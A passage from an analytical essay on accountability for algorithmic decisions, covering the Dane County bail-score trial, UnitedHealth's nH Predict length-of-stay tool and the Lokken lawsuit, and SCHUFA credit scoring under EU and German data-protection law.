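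*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age they were based on. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not influence which cases got a printout. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes she also heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

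Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published their analysis in September 2025. It uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint give these percentages:

| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| The PSA recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
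| The judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| The judge and the PSA disagreed | 30% | 24% |

Decisions made without seeing the PSA's recommendation matched it in 70% of cases, compared with 76% when the judge had the printout. Most of that agreement would have happened anyway, so the 76% figure alone would overstate how much the judge deferred to the PSA. The printout brought her decisions somewhat closer to the PSA's but did not change how often she imposed cash bail. When she disagreed with the PSA, she was usually more lenient.

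### Were the decisions better?

To judge a decision, Ben-Michael and colleagues ask what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond. They treat a decision as a mistake if the judge releases someone on a signature bond who then commits a crime, or demands cash from someone who would not have committed one. Researchers can count the first kind of mistake from arrest records, but not the second, because they never see how a defendant who had to pay cash would have behaved on a signature bond.

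Random assignment avoids much of this difficulty. Since the two groups were alike at the start, about the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Some of these defendants received that bond, and the rest faced needless cash bail. So if the printout increases the share whom the judge correctly releases, it must reduce the share facing needless bail by the same amount.

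The counts in Imai and colleagues' earlier paper illustrate this, although the researchers later updated the data slightly. Without the printout, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime. With it, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did. Needless cash bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points. The share of defendants who received a signature bond and committed a new crime also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%. On these figures, the printout reduced total mistakes by less than two percentage points.

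This could easily be chance, since the usual margin of error, calculated from the same counts, is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, which should narrow the margin somewhat, and found no significant improvement. The study found no sign of a large benefit, but it can't rule out a small benefit or a small harm. A separate analysis suggested that the recommendations the judge overrode were not necessarily the wrong ones.

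The PSA never decided cases by itself, so the researchers had to work out a range for how well it would have done. When the judge and the PSA both chose cash bail, they were right or wrong together. When the judge released a defendant on a signature bond against the PSA's advice, the records showed what the defendant did next. That left the cases in which the PSA would have released the defendant but the judge demanded cash, which made up 9% of the cases without a printout. For these, the researchers considered the best and worst possible outcomes.

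Even allowing for this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. It was not clearly better or worse at identifying people who would commit new crimes. The researchers gave the same information to Llama 3, an older language model, and it too was harsher than the judge.

Whether this makes the judge better depends on how one weighs the two mistakes. In the trial's data, the judge is clearly better than the PSA only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released. Under the threshold rule, someone who used that ratio would demand cash only from defendants whose risk exceeded 64%. Many voters probably think the crime is worse, and for them the trial doesn't settle whether the judge or the PSA is better. But the PSA was not clearly better under any weighting.

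The researchers also looked for cases in which seeing the PSA would help the judge, and found them only among defendants with fairly high scores and a flag for violence. Showing the PSA in those cases alone would have reduced the judge's error rate by just one percentage point.

These results come from one county and from less than half of the trial's cases. The judge may also have learned from the printouts how the PSA weighed different factors and applied this in the half of her cases without printouts, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. The researchers tried to limit this problem by studying only first arrests, and found no sign of it. They call the analysis an illustration of their method and say the final results are still to come.

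The trial nevertheless weakens the idea that a human decision-maker can make up for an opaque input. The Dane County judge had a simple formula, a list of its inputs and independent information about the case. She often disagreed with the recommendation, but seeing it did not measurably improve her decisions. A judge with a COMPAS score would have less information with which to correct it. The social workers in the Colorado trial did benefit from a score, but they discussed each family as a team.

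*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. It also finds that researchers know little about how judges respond to the scores or why their responses differ.

### Reasons, appeals and elections

In Bovens's terms, a sentencing judge is an actor who answers to a forum. She explains her decisions in open court, and an appeal court can order a new hearing. The Hackneys had far less recourse when they wanted to know about their family's score.

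The appeal court, however, mostly reviews the reasons the sentencing judge chose to give. In Wisconsin it presumes that her sentence was reasonable, and a defendant who says she relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The *Loomis* rules require her to name factors besides the score that support the sentence, which is easy when the defendant has a long criminal record. If the score did influence her, those factors will not show how much. The state Supreme Court largely had to take the trial judge's word for how much the score had mattered to Loomis's sentence. He may well have been right, but people do not always know what influenced them.

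The court also could not question the people who had designed the score. It refused Northpointe's brief, which would probably have kept the formula secret but could have answered some of the justices' questions about the tool's history and accuracy. That left the judge accountable for a score he could not explain.

Judges also answer to whoever puts them in office. Voters elect trial judges in Kentucky and Wisconsin, and the legislature chooses them in Virginia. If Albright is right about cover, the fear of a visible mistake affects bail decisions, and elections could strengthen that fear. But the scores did little to reduce imprisonment in Virginia either, so elections are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Virginia's judges may have a similar fear, because the legislators who choose them read the same crime reports as voters.

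Both kinds of scrutiny favour caution. Reporters can find out which judge released a defendant who then commits a crime, but neither they nor an appeal court can tell from the file that a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. The Dane County researchers could estimate whether needless bail had become more or less common, but only across hundreds of cases. A man in jail because he can't pay bail could not use their estimate to show that his own bail was needless.

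## Insurers: length-of-stay predictions and the reviewing physician

A doctor working for a health insurer decides from a patient's file whether the company will keep paying for a nursing-home stay, while a Wisconsin judge who uses a risk score must at least explain the sentence to the defendant. The insurer has a financial interest in the doctor's decision and may also have a prediction from nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will stay. Patients are suing UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over how closely its staff followed these estimates.

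The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. The plans are a version of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital, if the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only such a facility can provide. Anyone who wants to stop the payments therefore has to assess what the patient needs at that point.

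### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay from what happened to similar patients. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated it in 2023, in articles collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The program takes in details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and looks for similar people in a database of six million earlier patients. It then produces a six-page report. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the program estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help she will need, how likely she is to return to hospital and how long she will stay. It also shows where similar patients went afterwards.

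Much of what the program predicts is useful. A daughter who learns in the first week that her father will need a wheelchair ramp has time to get one built. An outside estimate can also help an insurer question a nursing home's bill, since nursing homes profited for decades from keeping patients as long as possible. Several former employees of naviHealth, the company behind the program, told STAT that the algorithm was helpful and that the problem was how managers applied it.

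But an average is a poor guide to when a particular patient should leave. If similar patients stayed 17 days on average, with stays spread evenly around that figure, half stayed longer. The database also records the care people received, which may not be the care they needed, much as Allegheny County's records track removals rather than abuse. When STAT asked, naviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the program's accuracy.

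### From an estimate to a denial

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. The subsidiary manages nursing-home care for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers, with about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors. Coordinators are nurses, physical therapists or other licensed professionals who deal with the patient and the nursing home. They use nH Predict to help set a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies. On that date, the coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a medical director. Medical directors are physicians, and only they can refuse payment.

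UnitedHealth Group says that the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Even if that is true, the estimate can affect the result by influencing the review date. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose her payments that day, when a review on day 30 would have given her nearly two more weeks to recover. The company answers that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway, and that the coordinator uses her own clinical judgement to set the schedule.

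Former coordinators say that managers left them little room for judgement. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) summarises STAT's main finding, which was that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later within 1%. Former employees told STAT that they risked dismissal if they missed the target, even when a patient qualified for more days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing its performance goals.

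A 1% margin leaves a coordinator very little room. If she has 50 patients, each with an estimate of 17 days, and the target applies to her whole caseload of 850 days, she can exceed the estimates by 8.5 days in total. LeadingAge, an association that represents nursing homes, told senators about a patient with an estimate of 13.2 days who had a prescription for intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Those 16 days would be almost twice the coordinator's allowance, and she could meet the target only by getting other patients out early. These coordinators had reason to fear for their jobs if they overruled a reassuring output, much as a radiologist may fear a malpractice suit if she overrules an alarming one.

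The target can also make nH Predict look more accurate than it is, just as a risk score can seem more accurate when it increases the foster-care placements it predicts. Stays that staff cut short to match the estimates could enter the database and make later estimates look well founded.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which his estate and another patient's estate filed, says he could not exercise for a month and then began physical therapy. UnitedHealth stopped paying on about 20 July, after less than three weeks, saying more days were "not medically necessary". His therapist's notes recorded paralysis and weakness. When the family appealed, the company replied that he could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming. The family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died,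 according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions. They also say that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, and that the company counts on few patients appealing. The company denies that the program makes the decisions. naviHealth's *Patients, Medicare coverage and data-supported tools* says that nH Predict is "not used to deny care or to make coverage determinations". A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

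The records of Frances Walter's case are hard to reconcile with the company's account. Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress or go to the bathroom without help. Records obtained by STAT show that a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. He may also have read her file and reached his own view. The case dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and involved a different insurer, so it cannot establish what happened to Lokken.

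STAT's evidence from 2021 includes a complaint by coordinators that one physician kept refusing care they had recommended. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company had not known of the complaint and trains its physicians to read every document.

### What the court will decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court will consider whether the company kept that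 promise, and can do so without deciding whether nH Predict is accurate or whether Lokken needed more therapy.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to tell the plaintiffs how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over documents about coordinators' pay and performance reviews, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to disclose the source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. The performance reviews may well be more useful than the code for establishing who made the decisions.

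The order did not resolve whether nH Predict determines coverage. It cited an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth's staff, training and review procedures arrived with its software, so the increase does not show how much the software contributed.

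Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members as well. The two sides can gather facts until March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. The plaintiffs also argue, in the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, that members overpaid for their insurance because of the company's conduct. If the court accepts this theory, members might recover something without each having to prove how long they needed to stay. Another plaintiff, William Hull, has died, and the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), filed in July, asked the court to let his executors take his place.

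### What reversals on appeal can tell us

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", an often-repeated figure. They derived it from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which they state "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it. Their 0.2% figure for how many people appeal comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans.

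Better figures are now available for a related decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing home at all. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS), examined requests made in June 2024 to 19 companies that cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The companies denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

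Consider 1,000 such denials. Patients appeal 180 of them and win 171. Nobody knows how many of the other 820 were wrong. If *q* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals they win, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong, the error rate for all denials is

*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *u* = 0.171 + 0.82*u*.

The 95% figure alone hardly narrows down the share of all denials that were wrong. That share is 17% if every unappealed denial was right, about 42% if 30% of them were wrong (*u* = 30%), and 99% if all of them were wrong.

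*u* is not necessarily lower than 95%. Among patients with a determined doctor or relative, those with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make *u* lower. But the sickest and most confused patients may have the strongest cases and be the least able to pursue them.

The calculation also counts every reversal as an error and every failed appeal as a correct denial. Some reversals may happen because a document was missing the first time, and a denial that survives one appeal can be overturned in a later one. Dolores Millam's doctor had told her to keep off her broken leg for at least six weeks, but her payments ended shortly after the 15 days that an algorithm had predicted. She lost her appeals to UnitedHealth and to an outside reviewer, then won in full before a judge.

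Reversal rates also vary with the kind of care. The American Hospital Association reports that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals. The 95% reversal rate for nursing-home admissions may therefore be a poor guide to decisions about when a patient should leave.

None of these figures measures the accuracy of nH Predict. The program estimates a number of days, so its error is the difference between that estimate and the time a patient needs. Reversals can reveal wrong denials, but nobody appeals when an insurer pays for longer than necessary. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspectors' data, and that its medical directors never relied on it to deny those requests. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal, but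 if the company is right, its doctors made those denials without the algorithm.

Patrick Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' association, complained that the inspectors ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of post-hospital care. Such variation could justify careful review, but it does not explain why insurers reversed nearly all of the denials when asked to reconsider them.

### A right that few people use

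An appeal can correct one patient's denial and still give the insurer little reason to make fewer mistakes. The insurer pays roughly what it already owed if the patient appeals and wins, and nothing if she doesn't appeal. If the inspectors' overall rates applied to wrong denials, an insurer would eventually pay in only 17% of them.

Suppose each reversal also carried a fine. For a wrong denial to cost the insurer as much on average as approving the care, the fine would have to be

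(1 − *q* × *r*) / (*q* × *r*)

times the cost of the stay, or about 4.8 times. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* puts the average traditional Medicare payment for a nursing-home stay at $16,000 in 2023, which implies a fine of nearly $78,000. Insurers have other reasons to avoid wrong denials, including their reputations and the cost of handling appeals, so the necessary fine might be smaller. But if only 0.2% of patients appealed, as the complaint suggests, even a very large fine would hardly matter.

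The patient is also in a nursing-home bed while she appeals. If payment stops, she has to leave or run up a bill she may never recover. Millam's bill came to almost $40,000. Gary Bent, recovering from brain surgery, faced three denials in quick succession. His wife won the first two appeals and lost the third. Even a patient with an 80% chance of winning each appeal has only about an even chance of winning three in a row. Bent went home with a fever, did not recognise his wife the next morning, and spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. We can't tell from this account whether a longer stay would have spared him the illness.

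Individual appeals also reveal little about patterns. A judge who finds that Millam should have stayed does not learn how many other patients lost their payments soon after the predicted date. The inspectors recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. The Medicare agency did not explicitly accept or reject their three other recommendations, including one to find out why so many first decisions are overturned on appeal.

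### Requiring a clinician to decide

Lawmakers have mostly responded by specifying who must interpret the case. The Medicare agency requires Medicare Advantage plans to assess the individual patient. In December 2022 it also proposed barring them from refusing care based on private criteria that traditional Medicare does not use. California's SB 1120 allows only a licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and other states have since passed their own laws. Such state laws may do little for patients like Lokken, because Tunheim held that federal law overrides most state claims about Medicare Advantage.

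These rules prohibit the simplest abuse, in which a computer refuses payment and nobody looks at the patient's records. They also give an appeal body a person to question. But UnitedHealth says a physician already makes every denial after an individual review, and a law about who signs the denial does not cover a manager who sets a 1% target. The pressure that former employees describe fell mostly on the coordinators, who were not allowed to deny anything but decided which cases reached the physician and when, and assembled the file he read.

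A signature also doesn't prove that the doctor read the file. The health insurer Cigna is fighting a lawsuit over a claims system called PxDx. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs allege that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. At that speed, a doctor could not have opened the patients' records. PxDx was not a predictive model, so the doctors had no opaque forecast to interpret.

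A quick check may be enough when the reason for refusing a claim is mechanical, such as a duplicate bill. The doctor adds no medical judgement in such cases, so the insurer could simply say that a computer rejected the claim. When a claim is refused because the care is medically unnecessary, the doctor's signature implies that he has considered the patient's condition. If he spent one second on it, that is false and may discourage her from appealing. Laws that require a clinician's decision would be easier to enforce if insurers also had to record which documents the clinician opened and for how long. These records would not prove that he had thought about the documents, but they would show if he had not had time to.

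Medicare's WISeR pilot is now testing AI tools for approving care in advance in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required such approval. KFF notes that the pilot covers a limited set of services, whereas Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024. If officials judge the pilot by the number of denials or the share reversed on appeal, they will have the same difficulty as the Lokken plaintiffs. But Medicare could give independent doctors a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed to review, without showing them what the tool had recommended. With 400 cases, it could estimate *u* to within about five percentage points.

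## The score maker: credit scoring and the SCHUFA ruling

UnitedHealth bought the company that made its length-of-stay predictions, so a patient's family knew which business to sue. When a German bank refuses someone a loan, she may have to deal with two businesses, because the bank may have refused her based on a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency that says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. The bank probably doesn't know why her score is low, and SCHUFA can reply that it didn't make the decision to refuse the loan.

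These scores matter for more than loans. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), companies regularly check the credit of people who open a current account or take out a mobile phone contract.

### The gap in Article 22

According to *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

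In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that uses the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 15 they can also demand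 "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "solely" was hard to apply when two companies divided the work. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, but the bank decided on the loan. If a loan officer had looked at the application, the bank could say that a person had made the decision. On that reading, neither company had made a solely automated decision, even if the officer refused everyone with a low score.

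### When a score is a decision

The CJEU closed this gap on 7 December 2023 by ruling that producing the score can itself be the automated decision. The court found that all three conditions of Article 22 held.

First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble includes "a measure" that significantly affects someone, and the CJEU considered this broad enough to cover a calculated probability that a person will pay her debts. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

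This reasoning treats SCHUFA's calculation of the score, rather than the bank's later refusal, as the decision. A loan officer's involvement can take the refusal outside Article 22, but he has no part in calculating the score. What he does still matters, but only as evidence of how much the score affected the applicant.

The court also considered what would follow if only the bank's act counted as a decision. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She might be entitled to one from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't have the information needed to give it. The court saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 in this way.

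Under the ruling, if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score, the agency may not produce it unless one of the exceptions applies. Germany had a law on scoring, section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because it regulated only the use of scores, not their production. The CJEU left that court to decide whether the law met the conditions for an exception; if it did not, SCHUFA had been scoring people without a legal basis.

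In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Boardman reads the ruling as placing the duty to comply with Article 22 on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". A bank whose computer refuses applicants without human involvement therefore remains responsible for its own decision.

### How much reliance is "strong"?

The court gave no percentage or test for strong reliance. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. Another court could hear different evidence about another kind of customer and reach a different result.

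"Refusal in almost all cases" is also weaker evidence of reliance than it seems. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. Many of them will have low incomes or unpaid debts, and the bank might have refused 70 of them from their payslips and bank statements alone. The score would then have changed the outcome for only 25. The Dane County judge, too, usually agreed with recommendations she had not seen.

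A better test would compare applicants just below the bank's threshold with applicants just above it. Their finances should be similar, so if the bank refuses 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, the score probably determines the outcome. The bank has these figures, but SCHUFA may not.

The SCHUFA ruling puts the score maker in an awkward position, because its legal duties depend on how its customers later use the score. The same score could be a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a certain number, but only information if a lender studies each applicant's finances. To be safe, an agency has to treat every score as a decision. It could instead try to avoid Article 22 by making its customers promise not to rely on the score too much. That promise should not help if the customers still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, but someone would have to discover that they were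 doing so.

### The right to an explanation

If the score is a decision, the person can ask how the agency arrived at it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what the agency must tell them. A mobile phone operator had refused CK, a woman in Austria, a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically and found that she could not be relied on to pay.

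The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not a sufficient explanation. The agency told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK went back to court.

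The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed at least four things:

- the personal data that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it was telling the truth.

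In February 2025 the CJEU took a different approach, holding that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The agency also can't excuse itself by saying its method is too complicated to explain. The court reasoned that people need the explanation because they can't properly contest a decision they don't understand.

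If the agency had sent CK a logistic regression with 40 weights, she would have had the whole method but probably still not have understood her score. The CJEU suggests it may be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might write that she has been at her address for eight months and that three years would have added 60 points. If she has actually lived there for eight years, she has found a mistake, and she can use her separate right of access to check the rest of her data.

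If the eight months are correct, this explanation is less useful for contesting the refusal. She learns what would improve her score but not whether it was right to count a recent move against her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call advice on improving the outcome "recourse", because it assumes the decision is valid and helps the person change her circumstances. Contesting starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong.

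The example also shows how hard it is to explain a decision that two companies share. Whether 60 more points would have got CK her phone depends on the operator's threshold. The agency may not know the threshold, and the operator may not know where the 60 points come from.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU ruled out this blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. In the *Loomis* case, by contrast, the judges upheld a sentence without seeing the formula behind the score.

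CK therefore gets an explanation she can follow, while an official can see the details needed to check it. This seems a sensible compromise, but it only works if the official has the time and skill to check. Her case shows why someone must check, because the explanation she received did not match the refusal. The process can also be slow. In her dispute over €10 a month, more than five years passed between the Austrian court's first ruling and the CJEU's answer.

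### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA introduced a simpler score on 17 March 2026. One score is to replace six for different industries, and it uses 12 criteria instead of 100, according to SCHUFA's answers to the newspaper Hallo Wochenende. The result is a number from 100 to 999, with higher numbers indicating better credit. Biallo (2026), a consumer finance publisher, explains that each criterion earns points and the total is the score:

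score = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₂

This makes it easy to give the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested. If a longer stay at the same address adds 60 points, it adds 60 however the person scores on the other 11 criteria. In a model that combines the criteria in more complicated ways, the effect of a move could depend on how many credit cards the person has, so a short explanation would be harder to write.

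The ruling may not have been the main reason for the change. BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, reports that SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began making the company's procedures more transparent shortly after she took office about five years ago, before the CJEU ruled. People seem to want to see their scores. More than 900,000 new users registered with SCHUFA and its app bonify between the launch and 20 April, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*.

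Some people complained to local consumer advice centres about what they found, and vzbv analysed complaints made between March and May 2026. A man with more than €300,000 available and no debts had a score of 695 and felt that it damaged him. Others lost points for changing banks to avoid fees or for moving house, and one asked, "What has my flat got to do with my finances?" Advisers had picked out particularly striking cases, so the complaints show what people wanted to dispute but not how common the problems are.

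Several of these criteria may well predict missed payments. A model can find that people who have just moved are more likely to default, even if no one knows why, and the prediction may still be unfair to a man who moved for a better job. The man with €300,000 has a different complaint, because SCHUFA does not record savings and his score therefore leaves out the fact that would matter most to a lender.

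A 22-year-old complained that the score treats normal features of being young as risks. SCHUFA says it doesn't use age, but it does count how long someone has had a credit card. Another complainant understood that full marks required having had one for more than 15 years, which is impossible for a 22-year-old.

People who saw the criteria also could not always correct them. One man told SCHUFA that it had the wrong date for his move to his present address. SCHUFA offered to change the date if he paid for an official certificate, but did not tell him where it had got the wrong date. Another man asked for a review, and SCHUFA told him only that his score was correct and could not be changed.

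The score that people can now inspect may not be the one their bank uses. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of companies have switched from the industry scores, including eight of SCHUFA's 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expects about half to have switched by the end of 2026 and gives the rest until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval. Until then, someone could study her 12 criteria, improve her total, and still not know why a bank using an older score turned her down.

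### Germany's new scoring law

Germany has also replaced section 31, the law that the Wiesbaden court doubted, with a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which takes effect on 20 November 2026. According to the text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the new section covers both producing and using a score, and so deals with the gap in the old law. It uses the exception in Article 22 for decisions that national law authorises, and sets conditions for doing so.

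A score may not be based on a person's age, sex, name or address, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health records. Nobody may score minors. The data must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method, and companies may not use the score for other purposes. An agency can count an unpaid bill only under certain conditions, for example after a court judgment, or after two written reminders and a warning if the person has not disputed the debt.

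Anyone who produces a score must, on request, tell the person which of her data and which criteria it used, how much weight the most influential ones had, how informative her particular score is, and who received it. She can also contest a decision based on a score, give her side, and have a human decide.

These last two rights seem to apply to different companies. The company that produces the score has the duty to explain, while the right to a human decision concerns the decision based on that score, which is usually the lender's. This division is more practical than the CJEU's ruling alone would suggest, because a SCHUFA employee can correct a record but can't grant a loan.

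Businesses objected to several of the rules. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) argued that an absolute ban on address and account data would endanger established methods of preventing fraud and work against consumers. The point about consumers has some force. A young woman who has never had a credit card but has paid her rent on time for three years might get a better score if the agency could see her account. But the same access would reveal where she shops and which doctors she pays.

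The retailers' association HDE wanted the new rules to apply only to credit agencies, according to its lobbying entry *Verbesserung der Regelungen zum Scoring im Entwurf für einen § 37a BDSG* (2024). That would have exempted shops that scored their own customers. In the final text, the rules for scores used to decide about a contract are not limited to credit agencies.

The address rule may cause the first dispute. The old law allowed scores to use addresses together with other data, but the new one bans address data altogether. It is unclear whether the ban covers how long somebody has lived at an address, which SCHUFA's new score appears to count. A motion in the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament, already calls for an early review of the law, which would consider, among other things, whether people should receive information without having to ask for it. At present, someone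 who doesn't know that they lost a contract because of a score has no reason to request an explanation.

### Reform in Brussels and London

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the present wording, a bank that relies on the contract exception may face the objection that a loan officer could have made the decision.

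The proposal would help lenders more clearly than score makers, since SCHUFA has no loan contract with the applicant. It does not redefine "decision", so the CJEU's reasoning about scores should still apply. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before the proposal can become law.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has gone further by replacing Article 22 through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules generally permit significant automated decisions but set stricter limits on those involving sensitive data. A company making such decisions must tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far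 the decision relies on profiling.

This test covers the loan officer who approves whatever recommendation appears on the screen. It is less clear whether it covers the score maker. British courts may consider the 2023 ruling but do not have to follow it, and a judge could decide that only the lender takes a decision. An applicant would then have rights against the lender if its officer had merely copied the score, but might not be able to get an explanation from the scoring agency under these rules.

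### What the score maker and the lender know

The best argument for holding the score maker accountable is that only it can find and repair certain mistakes. If a faulty calculation affects one person in 1,000, an agency with records on 68 million people has wronged 68,000 of them. A small lender might see three of them in a year and assume each is an ordinary bad risk. The Allegheny screeners could look up the original records and still missed the fault behind their tool's wrong scores, and a bank that receives only a number has less information than they had.

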